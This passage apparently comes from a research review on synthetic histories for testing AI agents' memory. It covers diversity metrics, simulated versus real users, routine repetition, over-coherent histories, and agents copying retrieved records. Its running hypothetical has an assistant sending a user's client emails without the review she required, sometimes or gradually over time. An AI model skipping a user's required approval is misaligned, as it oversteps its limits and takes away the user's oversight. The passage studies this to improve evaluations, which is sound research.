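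The first three measures rate set B as perfectly varied, although it contains the same request worded three ways. Karouzos and colleagues found the same problem in real output. On creative writing, the distinct n-gram score of one line of Olmo models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more alike even as their wording became more varied. Embeddings have the opposite weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of answers with different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8.

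Length can also distort the results. When Kambhatla and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to keep its answers about as short as human ones, its compression ratio fell from 2.77 to 2.57, compared with 2.51 for the human answers. Much of the model's apparent repetitiveness therefore came from the excess length of its answers.

### Ten real conversations

None of these measures would show whether the people in a history sound like real people. To find that out, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25 for *REALTALK* and had each of them chat with two others on a messaging app. Most pairs chatted for 21 days, and two pairs for 16. The participants had not met before, and the researchers asked them for friendly small talk and at least 50 messages a day, but allowed them to make things up. The ten conversations average about 17,000 tokens, a little more than LoCoMo's,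 so the researchers could compare the two collections directly.

Some differences are visible in the format. People made typos, used slang and sent 2.3 messages in a row on average, with one run of 68. Half the replies came within about two minutes, but one took nearly 28 hours.

Lee and colleagues used a classifier to assign each message one of 11 emotion labels, then computed the entropy of each speaker's labels (the sum inside the formula for N above, but in bits, with a maximum of 3.46). They used GPT-4o-mini to score the empathy of each message from 0 to 6. They report that the human speakers had a wider emotional range and differed from one another much more than LoCoMo's speakers, who showed too much empathy, even about bad news. They plot LoCoMo's scores without listing them, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge.

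The paper lists human scores for eight of the ten chats, and they are less uniform than its summary suggests. The participants formed three circles, one of four people and two of three, and chatted only within them. In the circle of four, emotional range runs from 1.04 to 1.53 bits and empathy from 2.29 to 3.53. In the other two, emotional range runs from 2.08 to 2.74 bits and empathy from 0.87 to 2.35. So one group of real people had the narrow emotions and high empathy that the paper associates with generated chat. Because friends pick up each other's manner, the sample is in some ways closer to three independent observations than to ten.

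Lee and colleagues also say that human conversations grow more intimate over time, while generated ones start out intimate. Their figures give little support to the claim about people. Of the 16 speaker scores for intimacy, five rise over the sessions, ten fall, and one stays flat. Four of the five that rise come from the circle of four.

There is better evidence that people write differently to different partners. One participant asked follow-up questions or checked understanding in 27 percent of messages to one partner and 15 percent of messages to another, though some participants changed much less. There is no obvious reason for text generated from a fixed persona to vary in this way, but the lack of variation would hardly show in an assistant's history with a single user.

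*REALTALK* has two limits as evidence about agent histories that matter more than its size. First, GPT-3.5 generated LoCoMo, and current models may write differently. Second, the participants were young people chatting with each other, whereas Dorota has no reason to show her assistant empathy or befriend it. The findings on typing, pauses and consecutive messages probably apply to agent histories better than the ones on emotion.

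### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to that of an agent and its user. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, from an existing benchmark. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

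For each feature of behaviour, the researchers compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29 percent of human turns, which gives a score of 6.7 out of 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns and people in 15.3 percent of theirs, for a score of 47.6. Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores with others for task outcomes and for ratings of the agent to produce an overall index. The best simulator scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. On communication style alone, the best simulator in the main comparison scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

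The simulated customers also gave more information at once and complained less. A person might say "This is ridiculous" and demand that the agent waive a fee, whereas a simulator would politely change course and offer its email address. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. If the same thing happens when a generator writes both sides, the target agent's synthetic history will contain too many successes and too few annoyed users. The study did not test this, and its customers were paid volunteers playing a part in a single conversation, so real customers may be ruder.

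### Values as well as tone

A generator can also misrepresent what people care about. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The personas discussed topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, a model stored a summary of the discussion and its effect on the persona's values, and later prompts included these summaries.

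Under the stricter of two criteria, only 44 percent of personas run on GPT-4o expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. The figure was 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 percent for Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model. After that, the values of only 2 to 6 percent of personas drifted. The share of personas with balanced views on both scales fell from 19.8 percent as assigned to between 7 and 13 percent at the end. The share with traditional, survival-oriented views rose from 10.3 percent to between 18 and 39 percent. Another language model judged the values, so Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate, but the shares shifted in the same direction for all three models.

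For someone writing a history, the early failure matters more than the drift, because a persona that starts with the wrong values tends to keep them, and every summary in its memory describes the wrong person. Atif and colleagues did not study traits such as patience or care about cost. If moderate levels of these traits also disappear, that would matter for agents, because Dabas and colleagues showed that such traits in memory can change the settings an agent chooses.

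The study also suggests that generated text is not always too uniform. GPT-4o's personas resembled each other in conversational style more than people in a comparison set did, but Gemma's were more varied. In content, the personas from all three models varied more than the people did, with average similarities below 0.6, compared with 0.73 for the people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise reports that some models' output is more diverse than the data it is meant to match. A generated history can therefore have users who all talk in the same way about an implausibly wide range of things.

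### What this does to a memory store

Retrieval depends on the right record being closer to the request than the others are. If records resemble each other, more of them will come close. Suppose a request has a similarity of s to the right record, and its similarities to the n other records follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected number of wrong records that rank ahead of the right one is

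n × P(Z > (s − μ)/σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable. Take Dorota's July request for lunch and 125 other sessions, with s = 0.80. If the others average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the right record is three standard deviations above them, and the expected number ahead of it is 0.17. If they crowd together at an average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the number is 2.8. An agent that retrieves three records would almost always find the right one in the first store and would miss it slightly more than half the time in the second.

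The numbers are invented, and a synthetic store may not be more crowded than a real one. Real users repeat the same chores, which produces near-duplicates that generated histories tend to lack. Simulated users also put more names and order numbers into each message, which may make records easier to tell apart in a search. A researcher can check by using the memory system's own embedding model to compare the similarities within the synthetic store with those in a sample of real logs.

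Retrieved records also affect how the agent writes. The study of memory management described earlier found that an agent's output tends to resemble the output in a retrieved record when the tasks are similar. If every stored reply opens with sympathy and ends with a question, the target agent has hundreds of examples of itself apparently doing so. (It may also notice that the voice isn't its own, which is a separate problem.) Any change in its behaviour could then come from the six months of recorded events or from the generator's style, and comparing it with an agent whose store is empty would not show which.

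### What the remedies achieve

Using several generators would probably only partly solve the problem, because different models often have the same habits. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. Those figures don't prove much alone, given what Schaeffer and colleagues found about answers with different ideas. Their content labels are stronger evidence. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 recent models compared it to a river in 80.5 percent of answers, and an older set of 43 models did so in 90.2 percent. Models do differ in style, as Atif and colleagues found with GPT-4o and Gemma, so using separate models for the user, the replies and the notes would probably help the parts sound different, but it probably wouldn't make Dorota's life less predictable.

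Adding detail to personas does very little to make the text more varied. Kambhatla and colleagues compared short personas, such as "a PR manager", with versions that added a clause of detail. Llama's compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text, was 2.71 with either kind and 2.77 with no persona. DeepSeek-V3's was 2.36 with no persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a detailed one. For Llama, an instruction to write less had a larger effect than any persona. Detail can also make a persona's values less likely to appear in the text. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic facts from a sample of 82 personas and left only the values, the share that expressed those values rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Gemini.

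Telling a simulator how people behave can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to the human rates, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Results for fine-tuning on human text are mixed. The four fine-tuned simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions, so the result is weak evidence about how the same training would affect a stronger model. Lee and colleagues had more success with a narrower aim. They fine-tuned a model on one of a participant's two conversations and had it continue the other. In 62 percent of cases, up from 40 percent, its messages matched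 the real ones in whether they asked or checked something, and the average error in empathy fell from 1.80 to 1.24. The content of the messages came no closer to that of the real ones. This may be good enough for a history, where a separate plan supplies the content, but the method requires real messages from the person to be imitated.

Asking for variety in a prompt is easy, and it can change some measures a great deal. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions in which the pooled answers' embeddings varied rose from about 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that a labeller could classify fell from 48 to about 35 percent, although more answers became impossible to classify. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that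 changes at the time of writing cannot solve the problem alone. Their experiment only switched off the model's reasoning, so it doesn't rule out better prompts, but the small gain in ideas from the poet prompt is consistent with their conclusion.

In verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one of them. Leaving the draw to a program makes sense because models can be bad at drawing at random. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that should have varied its digits produced a 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. However, the probabilities still come from the model, which may be wrong about how often real users do something.

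A history also needs the right amount of variety. *Sample What You Say* (2026) argues that, in sampling generally, restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a particular distribution. Startling imagery, for example, would not suit Dorota's lunch orders. A pipeline could measure how often real users send short messages, say please or complain, then have a program draw these features at those rates for each turn and tell the generator to follow them. Kambhatla and colleagues' length limit suggests that models can follow such instructions, though their study covers single answers rather than months of sessions. The human rates from Zhou and colleagues would be a starting point, but they describe people returning goods and changing flights, so an office assistant's history would require collecting messages from office workers.

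## The routine repetition that generated histories leave out

A generator can match how people type but still misrepresent what they ask for. Much of an assistant's work is repeating the same small task with a different date or name, and a pipeline that plans a history around events produces few of these repetitions.

### How often people repeat themselves

The most direct figure for how often chatbot users repeat themselves comes from a small study. *MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gave 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, a script that searched their own records for similar queries. The records held about 27,000 queries and went back an average of 332 days. On average, 31 percent of a participant's queries closely resembled one they had made earlier. This figure is rough because the script skipped queries of more than 256 tokens, which would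 exclude many pasted emails, and the study describes no filter for people who ask again a minute later because the first answer was poor.

Older work on web search handles quick retries better. For *Information Re-Retrieval*, Teevan, Adar and colleagues studied 114 Yahoo users between August 2004 and July 2005 and merged identical queries made less than half an hour apart. A third of the 13,060 queries exactly repeated one that the same person had made at another time, while only 7 percent had been typed by more than one user. Rates pooled across users, such as the duplicate prompts that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports for the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, are therefore a poor guide to how often one person repeats a request. Search data probably overstates how often people repeat requests to assistants, though, because nearly a quarter of the Yahoo queries were made to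 get back to a familiar website.

In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on a large commercial agent platform. Automated triggers started 35.8 percent of its 1.42 million tasks. Jobs with a median gap of half an hour or less between runs made up 88.3 percent of the recurring automated work. If Dorota's assistant checked her inbox every half hour, day and night, it would do so 8,640 times in 180 days. How many of those checks reach the memory store depends on the memory system.

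A stricter definition of routine gives a much lower number. Iyamu (2026), in *Activity Frames*, recorded 51 active days on one professional's computer and estimated that 9.0 percent of the activity consisted of recurring routines an agent could take over, or 7.7 percent when tested on separate data. A request to shorten an email may count as a repeat in Gill and colleagues' study but not in Iyamu's. Iyamu's figures come from one person, so they can't establish a general rate.

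People also settle into habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. Between the first and last quarters of a user's active days, the number of different purposes and subjects fell by about 10 to 30 percent, while most other habits hardly changed. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, less active users instead explored more over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users' requests became more alike, but people used a small set of phrasings for a much wider range of tasks. Repeated phrasing is therefore weak evidence of repeated tasks.

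### Short sessions, bursts and gaps

Most sessions are short. Half of those on Zheng and colleagues' platform needed at most two model calls, while the busiest 5 percent accounted for 56 percent of all calls. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of commercial model traffic, reports that just under 10 percent of requests to DeepSeek-R1 belonged to multi-turn conversations, which averaged 3.5 turns.

Timing is also uneven. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, the median gap between user-started tasks within a session was 82 seconds, but 1% of gaps exceeded eight hours. Most Bing Copilot users returned on only a few days, and Hicke and Tomlinson's high-activity group starts at 26 days in six months. Dorota, with 130 days, would be among the most active users, although people may well open an office assistant more often than a search chatbot.

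Abandoned sessions are harder to count. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each conversation completed the user's task, but two human annotators agreed on only 62 percent of a sample. Many of the WildChat conversations that the model marked incomplete contained no task. In one, the user only said "Hi", and nothing would prompt a planner to generate a session like that.

### Why generators write so little routine

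Most of the pipelines described earlier generate each session to convey a fact. Dorota's fortieth request to send a client email would add nothing new, so they would leave it out.

Routine sessions also cost as much to generate as other sessions of the same length. *DynamicMem* (2026), which does include habits, uses about 2.2 million tokens per user for 15 months, or roughly 5,000 tokens a day, compared with 130,000 in each of Zou's simulated days. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) uses only 20 synthetic users to limit the cost of generating their histories and running memory systems on them. On a limited budget, a developer will usually prefer a session that can supply a test question.

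Filters then remove some of the repetition that generators do produce. *MemFail* (2026), a stress test for memory systems, drops generated items whose Jaccard similarity to an earlier item exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the dataset. (Jaccard similarity is the amount of material two texts share divided by all the distinct material in both.) This makes sense for test items, where a duplicate adds work but no information, but the same filter would delete most of the chores from a record of six months of someone's life.

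Researchers clean real logs in the same way. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reduced WildChat from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000 by removing near-duplicates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models to play users, also removed near-duplicates, including a template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. A program probably sent that template, and keeping it would have distorted the training. But a simulator trained on filtered logs has less chance to learn how often people repeat themselves. Automated requests are also a normal part of an agent's history, even if they look out of place in a collection of chats.

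Some newer generators add routine. *LifeBench* (2026) revises its planned events two weeks at a time and inserts daily habits such as regular exercise. But these are habits in the user's life, and someone who runs every morning may never mention it to an assistant. The plan still has to specify whether the user makes the same request to the assistant every week.

### Filler and repetition

Benchmarks contain many sessions where nothing important happens, but most of these are filler. *MEME* (2026), a test of memory for changing facts, draws its filler from 17,034 LongMemEval sessions and 29,502 coding conversations from ShareGPT. A model compares the filler with every fact the test might use, so the pipeline can remove sessions that bear on an answer.

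Filler makes the store bigger, but few of the added records are similar to the request. Suppose Dorota asks her assistant to email a client, and the search returns five records. Forty earlier client emails will probably take all five places, while four hundred chats about Python and holiday recipes will hardly affect the results. A history can therefore run to millions of tokens and still contain none of the repetition that would affect what the agent does.

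### Forty-two client emails

Suppose that in January Dorota tells her assistant to show her every client email before sending it. Over the next six months the assistant does so 40 times. On two hectic afternoons it sends the email without showing her. In July she asks for another, and the search returns five of the 42 records at random. The chance that at least one of the five shows the rule being broken is

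1 − (37 × 36)/(42 × 41) ≈ 0.23

A planner writing a history of the same six months would probably keep both lapses, because they are the only client emails with a story attached, and might add four of the ordinary ones. Any five of those six records would include at least one lapse, and five chosen at random would include both two-thirds of the time.

| Records retrieved | Chance of a lapse, 40 routine records and 2 lapses | Chance of a lapse, 4 routine records and 2 lapses |
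|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 33% |
| 3 | 14% | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 100% |

The 23 percent figure assumes that all 42 records are equally likely to be retrieved. In practice, a search ranks them. Near-identical requests get almost the same score, so small differences in wording decide the order, and the record of a lapse may be worded differently from the rest. If Dorota wrote "no time, just send it" on those two afternoons, a search based on a calm request in July might rank both records last, and they would never be retrieved from the full history. A search based on a rushed request might rank them first in either history. The 100 percent figure doesn't depend on the assumption, because the thinner history has only four other records to fill five places, so at least one lapse is always retrieved.

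Some memory systems remove repetition themselves. *MemX* (2026) describes one that merges records with identical text and returns at most one record for each combination of type and tags. Without these steps, the top five results for queries about procedures were all variants of one template. If Dorota's 42 emails shared their tags, the system would return only the best match, as in the first row of the table. If the 40 routine records had identical text, the system would merge them into one, leaving three records, two of them lapses. So the harm from leaving out routine depends on the memory system as well as on the history.

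### Agents that copy their own records

Retrieving a lapse matters only if the agent imitates it. The main evidence that agents imitate their records comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, which ran three agents through long streams of tasks. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about patients' records, one planned a car's path in 2,000 driving scenes, and one classified 1,200 samples of network traffic by type of attack. For each new task, the agents retrieved similar past tasks along with what the agent had done in each. The coding agent retrieved four, the driving agent one, and the network traffic agent three. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini.

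As the stores grew, the retrieved tasks resembled the current ones more closely, and the agents' outputs resembled the retrieved outputs more closely too. For the clinical agent, the researchers measured this with software that detects copied code. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving tasks. The study plots these similarities as running averages, which makes it hard to tell how far a single record influences a single action. The effect on performance is easier to see in the percentage of tasks each agent got right:

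| What the agent added to its store | Patient records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that an automatic check approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Only correct results | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The clinical and driving agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, because they copied their mistakes along with their successes. Replacing the stored driving results with correct ones improved performance at once. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the version using its own results and the version using correct ones widened over time.

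In the same study, deleting records that no task had retrieved during the last 200 tasks shrank the clinical agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 and left its accuracy unchanged. This doesn't show that a history can leave out routine chores, because later tasks tend to retrieve the records of frequent ones.

Copying also occurs in other kinds of agent. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) examined 93 failures by an agent that carries out physical tasks using a fixed written memory. In 41 of them, at least a quarter of the points the agent moved to lay within a centimetre of a stored coordinate, and 27 of the 41 were on tasks with a single layout. When the agent tightened nuts, it reused stored positions for more than half its movements in all 14 successes and all 6 failures. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 115 failures with memory switched on, all on coding tasks that an agent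 had solved in all three attempts without memory. Agents tended to apply an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task.

None of these agents had a user like Dorota, who had a rule and broke it a few times. Duplicates were also removed from the clinical test set before the experiment. Applying the results to months of office chores is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the copying grew stronger as tasks became more similar.

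### Why the feedback needs repeated tasks

If Dorota asks for something once and never again, the record of it sits in the store with nothing to bring it back. If she asks every week, each record can affect the next one. A crude model shows what this does. Suppose the assistant retrieves one matching record at random, does what that record shows, and stores the result. If a of the n records are lapses, the next record is a lapse with probability a/n, and the expected share of lapses afterwards is

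(a + a/n)/(n + 1) = a/n

The expected share therefore stays where it began. However many more emails the assistant sends, it skips the check 5 percent of the time on average if it starts from the full history and 33 percent if it starts from the thin one. Individual runs drift from these averages, with a standard deviation that eventually reaches about 3 percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second. Real agents don't copy so blindly, and a note that states the rule could outweigh many records. But the model shows that letting an agent keep working after it loads a thin history would not necessarily repair the history.

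*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an old error that affects later behaviour from one that influences a new abstraction, such as a lesson. An error in a single record mainly affects tasks similar enough to retrieve that record, while a lesson can affect other tasks too. Notes can also overfit to near-duplicate episodes.

### Putting the routine back

The simplest remedy is a recurrence schedule. A program gives each chore an interval, some chance of a missed week, and a start and end date, and puts it on the calendar before a model plans the events. For a single chore, such as the 36 missing client emails, this would take only about 36,000 tokens, at a thousand per email. Doing it for every chore and then running all the sessions through the memory system would take much more compute.

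*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such a schedule. Its 114 synthetic users have an average of 326 sessions each. They repeat choices, make exceptions and change their habits amid ordinary tasks from the same field, such as banking or cooking. Agents then had to pick which of four actions fitted a user's habits. The best memory method was right 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The same model scored 42.0 percent when it instead read a compressed version of the whole history. Models still got many answers wrong when they were given the relevant sessions directly. So developers can write routine on this scale, but current agents learn little from it. The study had no lived histories for comparison, so it can't show whether added routine makes a history a better substitute.

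A schedule needs realistic rates, which are hard to get. Gill and colleagues' participants shared only totals, and Zheng and colleagues' trace covers only two weeks. WildChat is public, but it identifies people only by hashed IP addresses, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Even the regular WildChat users that Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno selected had a median of only 14 sessions. A developer with private logs could get better rates, so the main obstacle to this remedy is access to such logs.

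Researchers also need to be careful when stretching or compressing a log to fit a simulated period. When ServeGen enlarged a set of real conversations, scaling every gap between requests made the traffic very bursty, while scaling only the gaps between conversations made it steadier than the original. That experiment concerned server load, and nobody seems to have tested how log-based frequencies affect an agent's memory.

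The easiest way to write the repeats is to vary a few examples with a program. Teevan and colleagues' search logs offer a rough guide to how much to vary them. Among pairs of differently worded queries that led the same person to the same single result, simple edits explained about three-quarters, most often dropping a word, as in "walt disney world" and "disney world". The two queries in each remaining pair had little in common, so a model would have to write some of the repeats from scratch. MemX's results show that template variants affect what a search returns, but they don't show how an agent behaves afterwards.

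The assistant's replies have to vary too. Forty copies of one perfect reply would give the target agent forty examples of consistent behavior that it might not show on its own. Self-play avoids this but requires a full agent run for each request, so researchers might use it only for the chores that their probes are likely to retrieve. Dorota's client emails would take 42 runs, and the assistant might skip the check in ten of them or in none.

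## Histories that are too coherent

A history can contain realistic chores in realistic numbers and still be too coherent. It has too much *factual coherence* if the records contain no mistakes, outdated entries or unresolved contradictions. It has too much *narrative coherence* if every event has later consequences and early sessions foreshadow later ones. It has too much *psychological coherence* if people always state their motives and then act on them. Two invented logs of Dorota's spring show the difference.

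| Coherence | A generated log | A log with loose ends |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 3 June: Dorota says that Kettle Lane has replaced Olive & Rye. The assistant updates its note. | 3 June: Dorota orders on Kettle Lane's website. The assistant's note still names Olive & Rye. |
| Narrative | 25 February: Dorota mentions that Farrow's came ten minutes late. 25 March: Farrow's comes forty minutes late. | 25 February: Dorota asks for prices for a new coffee machine. She never mentions it again. |
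| Psychological | 25 March: Dorota says the partners hate waiting, and drops Farrow's for good. | 25 March: Dorota says she will never use Farrow's again. 22 April: She orders from Farrow's. |

These loose ends require the assistant to handle a note that is no longer true, a task that may still be open, and a user who doesn't follow her own rule.

### How the ending gets into the beginning

A generator often has the ending of a history before it writes the first session. Tavakoli and colleagues, for example, give their planner outlines of the later plans. If a model is told that Dorota drops Farrow's in March before it writes her February, a slightly late delivery is an obvious detail to add.

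A history can be too neat even when the model generates it without knowing what comes later. In AMemGym, Cheng and colleagues generate the changes in a user's life one period at a time, but they prompt the model to start each fact at a middling value, so that it can move either way, and to keep changes gradual and leave room for more. The life events that explain these changes must not imply any other changes. In real life, a new job may also disrupt many things outside the set of facts chosen for tracking.

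Quality checks then remove much of the remaining disorder. Annotators compared 748 items from 40 AMemGym conversations with the planned facts and found 99.2 percent of them consistent. Like AMemGym's near-perfect disclosure of facts, this consistency is useful in a recall test but may make the histories a worse substitute for lived experience, since people misremember dates and describe plans as if they had carried them out. It is unknown how often users do this with assistants, so it is hard to say what the right percentage would be.

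Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) use even stricter checks for Memora, the benchmark they built from simulated conversations in *From Recall to Forgetting*. Three models must agree that each conversation expresses the intended change and adds no other information. People then check a 5 percent sample and reject the whole batch if they find a single inconsistency.

### What comparisons with human stories show

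The evidence that models write overly neat plots comes from fiction and diaries, and it is mixed. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how early a story's ending becomes predictable. After each sentence, one model wrote 100 possible endings, and another judged how many failed to match the real one. In the last fifth of the story, 60.7 percent of the predicted endings were wrong for *New Yorker* fiction, compared with 21.5 percent for stories by leading language models. Stories by amateur writers were much closer to the models' stories, at 31.1 percent in one collection and 37.5 percent in another. The model that predicted the endings may also find other models' plots easier to guess.

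Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, compared nearly 7,000 short diary-like stories. Some described a recent experience, some retold it months later, and some were imaginary accounts on the same topics. For each sentence sᵢ in a story about topic T, they computed

c(sᵢ) = −(1/|sᵢ|) [ log p(sᵢ | T) − log p(sᵢ | T, s₀, …, sᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that GPT-3 gives the sentence and |sᵢ| is its length. A high score means that the earlier sentences make this one much easier to predict than the topic alone does. Imagined stories scored higher than remembered ones, and retold memories scored higher than fresh ones.

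This seems to support the idea that invented lives run too smoothly. However, Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar (2025) explain in *Context is Enough* that the topics in that calculation came only from the autobiographical stories. When a later analysis drew topics evenly from every type of story, the differences shrank substantially. Sunny and colleagues recommend using only the part of the formula that includes the earlier sentences. On that part alone, Sap and colleagues had found no difference between imagined and remembered stories. Without using the formula, Sap and colleagues also found that readers of a sample of 240 stories marked more minor events in the remembered ones.

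Human stories can also be more coherent than generated ones. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares 60 human stories about film clips with stories by five models about the same clips. The human stories were harder to predict but scored higher for coherence. *Echoes in AI* (2025) observes that models' stories often speed up without fully resolving the plot. So there is stronger evidence that generated plots are too predictable than that they are too coherent. Memory histories may still be more coherent than these stories, because their developers plan and check them carefully.

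### Users who always have a good reason

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what the humans had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, it no longer overestimated people's rationality, but it still predicted their choices poorly.

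The study also asked models and people to infer someone's preferences from a choice they had made. GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, because people also expect others to act rationally. This is a problem for anyone who uses human reviewers to check a history, since reviewers may well find it believable that Dorota always has a good reason for what she does.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A newer generator might therefore give Dorota believable tastes but make her too good at judging whether a caterer will be late again. Choosing between gambles is also very different from ordering lunch, and the instructions in a pipeline may matter more than the model's assumptions. AMemGym,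 for example, requires an explanation for every change in a user, so a user can't change her mind for no reason.

### Contradictions that generators make by accident

Generators also contradict themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find contradictions. GPT-5-Reasoning made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520, and the worst model made 3.664. Errors grew roughly in proportion to length. If this held for longer texts, a million-word history would contain about 11 contradictions at GPT-5-Reasoning's rate and 52 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's. These estimates are rough because *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per word in longer stories.

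These errors differ from the ones a user would make. They mostly concerned factual details and time, and tended to occur around the middle of the story, where the model was less certain of the next word. In one example, a patient is called Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. Dorota is unlikely to get her own name wrong, but she might forget to mention that a meeting had moved.

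Adding contradictions at random would therefore be a poor way to make a history more realistic. Suppose the store contains two values for the same fact. If the fact changed, the newer value is right. If a program corrupted one of the two records at random, the newer value is right only half the time. When a share c of the conflicts comes from real changes, an agent that trusts the newer record is right at a rate of

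c + (1 − c)/2

or 75 percent if half the conflicts are random. An agent with this history would have good reason to distrust its latest records, and researchers could mistake its caution for an effect of long use. The kind of error matters too. Zou's agent noticed passages of *Moby-Dick* in its conversations but accepted many plausible false details.

An automatic checker can also remove realistic details. Li and colleagues' list of errors includes abandoned plot elements and shifts in tone, which may be faults in a story. But every office has abandoned plans, and a pipeline that corrected everything on the list would remove the coffee machine from Dorota's log.

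### What agents do with outdated memories

A history in which every note is current can't show how an agent handles outdated notes, which today's agents often handle badly. Uddin and colleagues wrote Memora's histories for ten fictional professionals, covering a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions, and 37 percent of the memory operations change or delete something. Each answer earns points for valid facts and loses points for outdated ones. The maximum total across recall, reasoning and recommendation tasks is 300.

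Across six memory systems, the average penalty for outdated facts rose from 18.2 points in the weekly histories to 29.5 in the quarterly ones. Scores before the penalty also fell, so the share lost to the penalty rose from about an eighth to more than a quarter. A-Mem's score before the penalty barely changed, from 118.0 to 118.6, but its penalty rose from 9.1 to 37.9, so a test that checked only for the right facts would have missed its decline.

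Uddin and colleagues also read 25 wrong recommendations and traced 16 of them to outdated memory. In one, the user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography. Errors in the other tasks came mostly from incomplete retrieval. All six systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so agents with newer models may do better.

In MOMENTO, Merin and colleagues tested newer models as assistants for a restaurant service. The benchmark's 161 tasks depend on earlier sessions, which people wrote by role-play and which include contradictory updates. The assistants were warned that summaries of past sessions might be out of date and told to check time-sensitive details with a tool, but they often didn't. Of the ten tools they failed to call most often, most were for verifying or retrieving information, such as a customer's membership benefits. The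 best model, Gemma4-31B-IT, completed 78.26 percent of tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 47.83 percent in all three.

Merin and colleagues conclude that agents treat past sessions as a reliable guide to the present. They infer this from the missing calls but report no runs of the same tasks without a history, so some of the missed checks may have other causes.

In Memora, users state every change, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real use also includes unstated changes and contradictory signals. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without openly contradicting it. For example, Dorota might mention that the practice has hired a cook, which makes the note about caterers obsolete. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question, and they struggled to detect when one change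 invalidated related memories.

Removing old records from a history would not solve this, because outdated memories can still be useful, as *PACMI* (2026) notes. For example, Dorota's assistant needs the Olive & Rye record if she asks who supplied lunch in May.

### The circularity objection

A history can also be too neat a story about the agent. Suppose a generator writes a six-month history in which Dorota's assistant gradually stops showing emails to her before sending them. When researchers load this history, the assistant sends the next email without asking, but it may only be continuing the story.

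| Premise | How well it holds |
|---|---|
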